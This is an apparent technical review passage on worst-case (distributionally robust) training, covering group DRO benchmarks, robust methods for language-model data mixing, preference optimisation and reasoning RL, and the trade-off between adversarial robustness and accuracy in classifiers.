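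| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three data sets, discarding averages 82.2 per cent and group DRO 81.3, and the differences are within the variation between runs. ERM does far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, where it reached 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.8 on CelebA. Much of group DRO's original advantage on these two data sets therefore disappears when ERM is tuned more thoroughly for the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues did not report average accuracy, so their results don't show which method loses the least of it.

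They suggest that group DRO does better on MultiNLI because the misleading clue appears in only a small part of the data. Balancing removes the link between clue and answer completely but discards or underuses most examples, whereas group DRO shifts weight only as far as the losses require. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 per cent, slightly below ERM's 66.4.

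Discarding data to balance the groups depends much less on regularisation than group DRO or equal sampling does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and by 12 for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 for discarding. A maximum-margin classifier depends on the examples closest to its boundary. Discarding can remove some of those examples and so move the boundary, whereas reweighting leaves them in place. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding data helps the worst group in a model with heavy-tailed data.

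*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested a harder kind of change, in which the test data come from a source absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven collections of images. Carefully tuned ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy and group DRO 65.5, and most of the gap came from a single collection. No method beat ERM by more than one point, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that better tuning might also improve the other methods.

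This result is consistent with the gains on known groups, because group DRO guards only against new mixtures of the groups it was trained on. If those groups are photographs, cartoons and paintings, the guarantee does not cover sketches.

### Methods that look for the groups

Labelling the groups is expensive, so several methods try to infer which examples should get more weight. *Just Train Twice*, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, first trains a network briefly with ERM. It then trains a second network on data that repeats the examples the first one got wrong many times, on the assumption that these are mostly examples where the misleading clue fails. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, this method had a mean worst-group accuracy of 74.1 per cent, little better than ERM's 73.5. Sampling each class equally often, which also needs no group labels, reached 76.2.

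All three figures rely on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the mean fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice and by 15.6 for ERM. Group DRO lost 14.9 points even though it still had group labels for training. A modest set of validation examples with group labels may therefore be more useful than group labels for the whole training set.

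A newer approach forms the groups during training. In *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026), a small auxiliary network sorts examples into a few latent groups according to how the main model represents them. Training then concentrates on the group whose largest losses have the highest average. Their version also uses information about which demographic a sentence mentions, and they report that it reduces bias in language models with little effect on performance. Because it uses that information, the result is not evidence that the method would find a minority nobody had thought to specify.

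## How is worst-case training used on language models?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually train one in stages, first on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on people's preferences between responses, and often on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have tried worst-case objectives at each stage. The worst case is taken over the mixture of text sources in the first stage, the preferences in the second and the mix of problems in the third. Most of the papers report gains over ordinary training, but few include the comparisons that would show whether the worst-case objective caused the gains.

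### Mixtures of text sources

A pretraining collection combines sources such as web pages, books and computer code. If each source is a group, group DRO raises the weight of the source with the highest loss. This works badly for text, because some sources are hard to predict however good the model is. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of text in source *k* and $P_\theta$ the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

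$$L_k(\theta)=H(P_k)+D(P_k\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The first part is the source's entropy, which is the loss even a perfect model would have. The second is the relative entropy between the source and the model, which training can reduce.

Suppose a model's loss per token is 4.1 on poetry and 1.8 on code, and even a perfect model would have losses of 4.0 and 1.0. Group DRO puts its weight on poetry because the loss there is higher, though it can fall by at most 0.1, compared with 0.8 on code. Subtracting the unavoidable loss from each source's loss gives Savage's regret, with the sources as the states. The unavoidable loss is the entropy of the text, which nobody knows for real text, so researchers subtract a reference model's loss instead.

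In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied worst-case training to a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. They grouped text by topic and trained for the worst mixture in which no topic exceeded a fixed multiple of its usual share, as in CVaR. When they trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews and tested on reviews alone, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

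Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to much larger models in *DoReMi*. They first train a small reference model on the default mixture. They then train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_k q_k\,\big[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Finally, they average the weights *q* over the proxy's training and use the averages as a fixed mixture to train a large model in the ordinary way. On the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, they used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on a set of test tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

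The method can go wrong when the reference model has seen too little of a source. If the default mixture contains little code, the reference model may have a loss of 1.7 per token on code instead of about 1.0. The excess in the example is then only 0.1, and code looks inherently hard when the default mixture just neglected it. Repeating the procedure, using each new mixture to train the next reference model, can correct some of this.

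DoReMi's advantage shrank in later comparisons. In *RegMix*, Qian Liu and colleagues (2024) trained many tiny models on random mixtures and fitted a regression to predict the best mixture. Their choice matched or beat DoReMi's with about a tenth of the computation. In *Aioli*, Mayee Chen and colleagues (2024) found that no existing mixing method they tested, including DoReMi, consistently had a lower average perplexity than sampling equally from every source. DoReMi's earlier advantage may have arisen because the Pile's default mixture was easy to improve on.

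### Doubt about preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that people prefer. It makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. For a prompt *x* with responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, let

$$h=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right),$$

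where π_θ is the model, π_ref is the frozen copy and β is a constant. A large positive *h* means that training has moved the model strongly towards *y*₁. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʰ) if people prefer *y*₁ and ln(1 + eʰ) if they prefer *y*₂.

Labels can be wrong, and they increasingly come from other models instead of people. Earlier robust versions of DPO let Nature change the whole distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this guards against prompts and responses that would hardly ever occur, and usually requires approximations. They let Nature change only the preferences. If the data suggest that a share *q* of people prefer *y*₁, Nature may choose any share *p* with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ *rq*(1 − *q*), which is a chi-square ball of radius *r* around the estimated preference for that one pair.

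The two losses differ by exactly *h*, so Nature moves *p* as far as it can against the response that the model favours. As long as *p* stays between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss is

$$q\ln(1+e^{-h})+(1-q)\ln(1+e^{h})+\sqrt{r\,q(1-q)}\;|h|.$$

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on confidence, and the penalty is largest where people disagree most. Because the penalty contains an absolute value, it can set *h* to exactly zero, much as the lasso does with weights. Suppose *r* = 0.1 and each pair is treated on its own. If 70 per cent of people prefer *y*₁, the target preference is 70 per cent under ordinary DPO and about 56 per cent under the robust version. If between 35 and 65 per cent prefer *y*₁, the robust target is no preference between the two responses.

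The penalty is zero when *q* is 0 or 1. A data set with a single vote per pair therefore gets no protection unless the user first softens the labels, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.95.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, with a model of about 3 billion parameters. They used another model's scores as the true preferences and reversed a share of them for training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the trained model's response scored higher than the preferred response in the data.

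| Method | Correct preferences | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Earlier robust version (DrDPO) | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Robust preferences, *r* = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| Robust preferences, *r* = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| Robust preferences, *r* = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

At 30 per cent noise, both older methods did better on this measure than the new method, although the paper's text claims that the new method wins at every noise level. When GPT-4o mini judged the responses instead, the new method beat both older methods only at 60 per cent noise.

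That last setting is a peculiar test because reversing 60 per cent of preferences also reverses the majority preference in the training data. If 90 per cent of people favour *y*₁, for example, only 42 per cent appear to. Every apparent share then lies between 40 and 60 per cent, so with *r* = 0.1 the robust method ideally learns nothing from any pair. That is the right response to misleading data, but the main results leave out the fair comparison, which would be with the model before preference training.

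In a second experiment, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can call only some of the enrolled mothers each week. With correct preferences, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and the robust method won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of the preferences reversed, DPO won 45.0 per cent and the robust method won 63.9 per cent. Oddly, the robust method did much better with worse data. No theory predicts this, so the differences may partly reflect chance.

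Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let Nature reweight passages within the model's own responses rather than the human comparisons. They start from a method that uses a DPO-trained model to reward individual tokens. They cut each response into passages wherever the model gave the next token a probability below 5 per cent, since such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. One version weights passages exponentially by their loss. The other minimises the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which equals Duchi and Namkoong's worst case only when no weight would be negative.

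Llama 3 was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested on other problem sets. Compared with the token-reward method, the standard-deviation version raised accuracy from 73.2 to 78.7 per cent on grade-school problems, from 66.0 to 66.8 per cent on the same problems in Spanish, and from 18.0 to 22.4 per cent on 500 competition problems. The last gain is 22 more problems solved, based on a single training run.

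Jin and colleagues also tried the robust objective without the token rewards. Compared with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, it raised accuracy on the grade-school problems by 4.2 points but lowered it on the competition problems from 17.0 to 14.2 per cent. The competition problems are harder, and protection against a change in the problems should have mattered more there.

### Problems grouped by difficulty

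In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program marks them. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method, scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for that problem, and dividing the result by the standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive scores more likely. The "group" is the set of attempts at one problem and is unrelated to the groups in group DRO.

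Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add groups of problems. They sort problems into ten bins according to how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded, and move problems between bins as the model improves. Each bin *b* has a score $S_b$, which follows its mean loss $\bar\ell_b$ and determines its weight $\omega_b$:

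$$S_b\leftarrow 0.88\,S_b+0.12\,\bar\ell_b,\qquad \omega_b=e^{0.65\,S_b}.$$

The training step multiplies the scores of all attempts in the bin by this weight, up to a maximum of 15. In the original group DRO update, the effect of old losses on the weights never fades. Here it fades gradually, which makes sense when the bins keep changing.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on about 14,000 mathematics problems and compared the results with those of plain GRPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first figure is the unweighted average over six columns of benchmark results, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

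| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.8 / 50.7 | 29.7 / 55.7 | 30.0 / 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 38.0 / 56.3 | 43.6 / 63.7 | 43.5 / 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 43.6 / 62.0 | 46.9 / 67.6 | 46.1 / 67.8 |

These results come from each run's best checkpoint. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group scores only for a small separate study on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9 per cent with GRPO to 39.6 per cent. A simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7 per cent.

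The last column of the table comes from a different method, which leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per bin, keeping the mean at four. If more attempts reduce the noise in the training signal, the best number for each bin is proportional to the square root of its variance, a rule statisticians call Neyman allocation. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, using 2 and 6 attempts instead of 4 each lowers the average noise from 1.25 to 1. The paper describes the controller that sets these numbers as an adversary, but its stated aim is to help the learner. The method did about as well as the worst-case reweighting.

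The reweighting put most of the weight on bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight attempts succeeds 60 to 90 per cent of the time, rather than on the worst group, the problems that the model almost never solves. GRPO's scoring may explain this. The scores for each problem add up to zero by construction. By the paper's formulas, the mean loss of a bin is therefore close to zero whenever the attempts come from the current model, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails. If all the attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from them whatever their weight.

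### Tracking the worst data source

The worst group can also change during training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, treat each data source as a group and compare the model at every step with the best minimax solution θ\*:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k L_k(\theta_t)\;-\;T\max_k L_k(\theta^*).$$

This regret differs from Savage's because it subtracts the same amount for every source, rather than the smallest loss attainable on each. The method can therefore still focus training on a source that is inherently hard.

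At each step the trainer sees only the loss on the source it has just sampled. The method picks the source with the highest recent average loss plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$k_t=\arg\max_k\Big\{\hat L_k+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat L_k$ gives more weight to recent losses, *c* is a constant, and $N_k$ counts past samples of source *k*, giving less weight to older ones. If each step shrinks the count by 2 per cent, a source that goes unsampled for 35 steps has about half its former count and a bonus about 42 per cent larger. The method therefore keeps returning to every source. In practice the researchers randomise the choice so that one batch can mix several sources.

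For convex losses, they prove that the average regret per step falls roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/4, where *T* is the number of steps, so halving the regret takes about 16 times as many steps. They also show that no method can do substantially better with such limited information. Neither result covers the non-convex losses of language models.

They tested the method in ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, in DPO and in GRPO. Each table cell gives accuracy on the worst source and then average accuracy, in per cent. "Best rival" is the competing method, other than uniform sampling, with the highest worst-source accuracy.

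| Training and model | Uniform sampling | Dynamic regret | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 / 39.4 | 28.5 / 37.9 | 27.7 / 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 / 26.0 | 24.2 / 25.3 | 23.2 / 26.3 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 / 80.5 | 79.3 / 81.6 | 80.3 / 82.4 |
| DPO, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 / 81.1 | 77.4 / 81.9 | 80.2 / 81.8 |
| GRPO on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 / 29.0 | 21.8 / 28.7 | 21.7 / 29.8 |
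| GRPO on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9 / 84.1 | 84.9 / 87.7 | 82.6 / 85.6 |

Fine-tuning used mathematics and general instructions as its data sources, DPO used code, science and multilingual prompts, and GRPO used three kinds of puzzle and four kinds of common-sense question. Dynamic regret beat uniform sampling on the worst source in all six comparisons, but average accuracy fell in three of them.

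Some of the gains are small or rest on little data. The common-sense percentages are consistent with a worst source that has only 86 test questions. If so, the 7-point gain amounts to six more correct answers. Only the first DPO row averages several runs. The mean gain across its three matched pairs of runs is 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

The best alternative in that row trains a separate specialist model for each source and samples according to the excess loss over the specialists, which is DoReMi's form of regret. It did about one point better than raw loss on the worst source, but the two performed equally well on Llama3.2-3B. Raw loss may be good enough when the sources are about equally hard, and it doesn't require training specialists. In this experiment, dynamic regret added almost no time per training step.

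### Worst case or curriculum?

A curriculum chooses examples according to how much the model can learn from them at the time. Worst-case weights can unintentionally act as a curriculum, because the model often has the most left to learn from sources with high losses. Three kinds of control help to separate this curriculum effect from the effect of the worst-case objective itself.

One approach, used in DoReMi, is to take the data weights from a worst-case run, fix them, and train a model on them in the ordinary way. In DoReMi's tests with models of equal size, the proxy model, which was trained on the worst-case objective, usually did worse than an ordinary model trained on the mixture the proxy had found. The benefit therefore came from the mixture, which the worst-case objective helped to find.

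Another useful control is to fix the weights in advance, without a worst-case run. Zang and colleagues tried weights based on estimates of how low the loss on each source could go. These gave the best worst-source accuracy of any method tested on Llama3.2-3B, 80.2 per cent, but only 75.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B, which was below uniform sampling. Adapting the weights during training is therefore not always necessary, but fixed weights that work well for one model may fail on another.

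The most direct test compares a worst-case sampler with one designed as a curriculum. Zang and colleagues compared dynamic regret with DUMP, which favours the sources where GRPO's scores suggest the model has most to learn. Dynamic regret did better on the worst source in all seven comparisons across models and tasks, by 2.4 to 8.1 points. DUMP beat uniform sampling in only three of the seven. These results are the best evidence that aiming at the worst source, and not just at useful examples, improves accuracy there. But they come from single runs, and DUMP was not designed to maximise the worst score.

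Panaganti and colleagues' gains look more like the effect of a curriculum than of worst-case training, since the weight went to problems the model could already solve some of the time and a method without a worst-case objective did equally well. They acknowledge that they have not tested all the parts of their system separately. A useful test would be to train with constant extra weight on bins 6 to 8. If that matched their results, the adversary would be unnecessary.

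No large developer appears to have reported training a released model on a worst-case objective of this kind. DoReMi came partly from researchers at Google, and Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent, but both papers describe research models. According to its report on Llama 3 (2024), Meta chose the text mixture by training small models on candidate mixtures and predicting how a large one would perform. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) also describes experiments with small models. Developers publish few details of their training, so some may use worst-case methods without saying so.

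## Does robustness have to lower average accuracy?

Robustness sometimes has to lower average accuracy, even with unlimited data and computing power. This happens when the most accurate predictor depends on information that an attacker can change. Nobody has shown that this is true of the standard image-recognition tasks, but on the harder ones, robust networks are still clearly less accurate than the best ordinary networks.

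The losses in the earlier examples were under 1 per cent of the objective in the NETLIB planning problems, between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of average accuracy for group DRO, and 7.9 points for Mądry and colleagues' wide network. Such a loss can come from the problem itself, too little data, or the training method and the network. The earlier proof about restricted Bayes rules covers only losses that come from the problem, and these are zero if a single classifier can achieve both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness.

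### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no such classifier exists. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals *y* with probability *p* (say 95 per cent) and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* other features is normally distributed with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

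With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

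Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict, including non-linear ones. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can shift each feature by 2η or more, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see why, say that the weak features "point to" a label if they have the distribution that goes with it. Let *A* be the probability, averaged over the two labels, that the classifier predicts a different label from the one the weak features point to when the reliable feature points to the same label as they do. Let *B* be the same probability when the reliable feature points to the other label. Without an attack, the weak features point to the true label, and the reliable feature does too with probability *p*. The error rate is therefore *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*, which by assumption is at most δ.

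Under the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, so the classifier is right only when it contradicts them. This has probability *B* if the reliable feature is correct and *A* if it isn't. Since *p* is at least ½,

$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With *p* = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. At 95 per cent clean accuracy the limit is 95 per cent, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it. At intermediate clean accuracies, choosing at random between this classifier and the average of the weak features comes close to the limit. For example, using the reliable feature 18 per cent of the time gives a clean accuracy of 99 per cent and a robust accuracy of about 17 per cent.

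The proof doesn't involve training data, so more data cannot help, but it does depend on the size of the attack. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7 per cent of the time, and it would be more accurate than the reliable feature with or without the attack.

Ordinary networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. According to one of its fitted curves, the change needed to fool a network is about two-thirds smaller at 80 per cent accuracy than at 60 per cent. But this is weak evidence of an unavoidable conflict, because ordinary training does not favour reliable features.

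### Separating mistakes from vulnerable answers

An attack succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong or because a small change makes a correct answer wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, count the two cases separately. (El Ghaoui, one of the founders of robust optimisation, is a co-author.) The first case is the *natural error*, the ordinary error rate. The second is the *boundary error*, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of its decision boundary:

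$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Their example divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, and the attacker can move each input by up to ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but the attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100 per cent. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50 per cent and no boundary error. Unlike the reliable feature in the previous example, the labels here contain no noise, so the conflict arises only because the classes are too close together.

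Suppose that we weight the boundary error by a number *c*. The split gives

$$R_{\text{nat}}+c\,R_{\text{bdy}}=(1-c)\,R_{\text{nat}}+c\,R_{\text{rob}}.$$

For *c* between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of ordinary and worst-case error, similar to Hodges and Lehmann's compromise. In the striped example, the classifier that follows the stripes scores *c* and the constant one scores ½, so the constant classifier is better once *c* exceeds ½. If *c* is above 1, the weight on natural error becomes negative. A correct but vulnerable answer then counts as worse than a wrong one, whereas the pure worst-case objective treats them as equally bad.

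Error rates change in jumps, so one can't train a network on them directly. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth losses. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output, *x*′ is an altered input and β sets the weight. The second term compares two outputs of the same network. In Goodfellow's weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial losses, by contrast, the worst-case term compares the altered input's output with the true label. The second term of TRADES therefore needs no label, and one can also compute it on unlabelled data. Because the two terms are different kinds of loss, β is not on the same scale as *c*, and a β above 1 does not mean that the network would rather be wrong than vulnerable.

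The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at different values of β. The last column gives the percentage points of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained, compared with the row above.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 0.51 |
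| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 2.2 |

The loss of average accuracy grows as protection increases, as on the convex trade-off curve in Wald's setting. The earlier proof concerned the best possible rules, though, and some evidence suggests that these networks are far from that. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6 per cent clean and 49.1 per cent robust accuracy. Under the same attack, Mądry and colleagues' method scored 87.3 and 47.0 per cent, and a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial losses scored 85.3 and 45.9 per cent. TRADES did better on both measures, so part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the training method.

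TRADES is still a common baseline. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a later implementation of TRADES reaches 84.3 per cent clean accuracy, and 55.2 per cent robust accuracy under a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack. The TRADES penalty works less well with many classes. *THAT* (2021) explains that the many classes with almost no probability then dominate the penalty, although they hardly matter for the prediction.

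### How much data does robustness need?

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be hard to learn from a small sample. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1 per cent clean error. If the attacker can shift each of *d* features by ε, learning a robust classifier takes a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√*d*. No algorithm can succeed with fewer, up to a logarithmic factor.

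Suppose there are 10,000 features, the class means are +1 and −1 in every feature, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. Most of the noise cancels out across the features, so the score on a new example of class +1 is still about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The clean accuracy is over 99.9 per cent.

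But noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack. The attacker can push every feature in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, so with ε = 0.5 the score falls by over 20,000 and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging five examples makes the weights less noisy and raises robust accuracy to just over half. With ten examples, robust accuracy is over 99 per cent and clean accuracy is almost perfect. The problem itself therefore doesn't force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, unlike Tsipras and colleagues' example.

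The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the features. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each altered feature back to +1 or −1 removes small changes completely, and a single example is then enough. Mądry and colleagues' digit-recognition network used similar thresholds, which may help explain why robustness is much easier on handwritten digits than on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially resisted attacks on almost all its training photographs but on only 47 per cent of the test photographs.

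In linear regression, some trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy remains even with unlimited data. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated it exactly for independent, normally distributed features and an attacker who can change each input by a vector of limited length. As in El Ghaoui and Lebret's problem, smaller weights reduce the damage but make ordinary predictions less accurate. With unlimited data, the best compromise is to shrink all the true weights by the same factor.

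Suppose that the unavoidable noise has a variance of 1 and that, with the true weights, the attacker can shift a prediction by half a standard deviation of the noise. If the true weights alone produce a variance of 1 in the target, their formulas give these expected squared errors:

| Share of the true weights kept | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
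| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The last row is the most robust choice. Keeping 80 per cent of the weights achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in error under attack, with about a sixth of the full increase in ordinary error.

With limited data, adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues show that it lowers the ordinary error when the model has more weights than training examples, and raises it when there are many examples. This fits the earlier result that guarding against errors in the features acts much like ridge regression. When there is little data, this regularisation can reduce the ordinary error by more than the unnecessary protection increases it. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped with little data and hurt with more, in networks trained on handwritten digits. More data can therefore widen the gap between robust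 and ordinary models, as *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also argues.

Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that training on altered examples can raise ordinary error even when every label is correct and the true model is perfectly robust. In a small regression problem that illustrates this, the target is always 2(*x*₂ + *x*₃), so the first feature is irrelevant. The features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 1, 0.01 and 1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 2, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit it.

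These weights are (0, 0, 2). They omit the effect of the second feature, but that feature hardly varies, so the average squared error on new inputs is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. When the altered example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 2, is added, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2). These are closer to the true weights (0, 2, 2), but they wrongly include the first feature, which varies a lot, so the average squared error rises to 1.01.

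Unlabelled inputs solve this problem because they show which features vary. The learner can choose new weights that fit both examples and change the original model's predictions on typical inputs as little as possible. This gives weights of about (0.02, 1.98, 2) and an error of 0.0004. The method is called robust self-training, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression its ordinary error is never higher than the original model's.

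Unlabelled photographs help neural networks too. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 of them to CIFAR-10, with labels guessed by an ordinary network, and trained with a version of TRADES. Their network reached 89.7 per cent accuracy on clean images and 59.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The later TRADES implementation mentioned above, which used the same network design without the extra photographs, scored about five points lower on clean accuracy and four points lower on robust accuracy. Extra data reduced the loss of clean accuracy on this task but did not eliminate it.

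### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off on standard image collections comes from current methods rather than the images. They measured the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference in any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can change each value by only 0.031. Classes in the digit collections and a simplified version of ImageNet were also further apart than the attack's limit, after a few duplicates and very noisy images were removed from two of the collections.

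Such a separation implies that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and assign each input to the class that contains the image closest to it. If an attacker changes an image by less than *r*, it is still within *r* of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than *r* from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. On the earlier trade-off curve, the most accurate rule is then already as robust as possible, so robustness doesn't lower average accuracy.

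The proof does not cover the examples of Tsipras and Zhang, because neither satisfies its condition. Tsipras's normally distributed features overlap between classes, and Zhang's neighbouring stripes touch. Yang and colleagues also point out that Tsipras and colleagues' bound requires attacks large enough to swap the means of the weak features, whereas the usual attacks on photographs are far smaller than the distance between classes.

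However, Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the collections. They acknowledge that images of different classes may be closer together in the full distribution, though the test sets suggest that such cases are rare. Separation in a sample also doesn't show that a simple rule connects the images to their labels. If all the images in a collection were far from each other, the classes would be separated under any labelling, even a random one that no method could learn.

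The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible image of each class. With only a training set, the nearest training image may be far away and belong to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for a task while the networks we can train still depend on fragile features. Training these networks to ignore those features would lower their accuracy.

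Yang and colleagues' experiments support the view that learning is the difficult part. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 100 per cent in training and 93.8 per cent in testing, while an adversarially trained network had 99.8 per cent in training but only 83.5 per cent in testing. Yang and colleagues then added dropout to reduce overfitting. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised TRADES from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent clean accuracy and from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent robust accuracy. It improved the ordinary network by less, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 that gap shrank only from 8.3 to 7.4 points.

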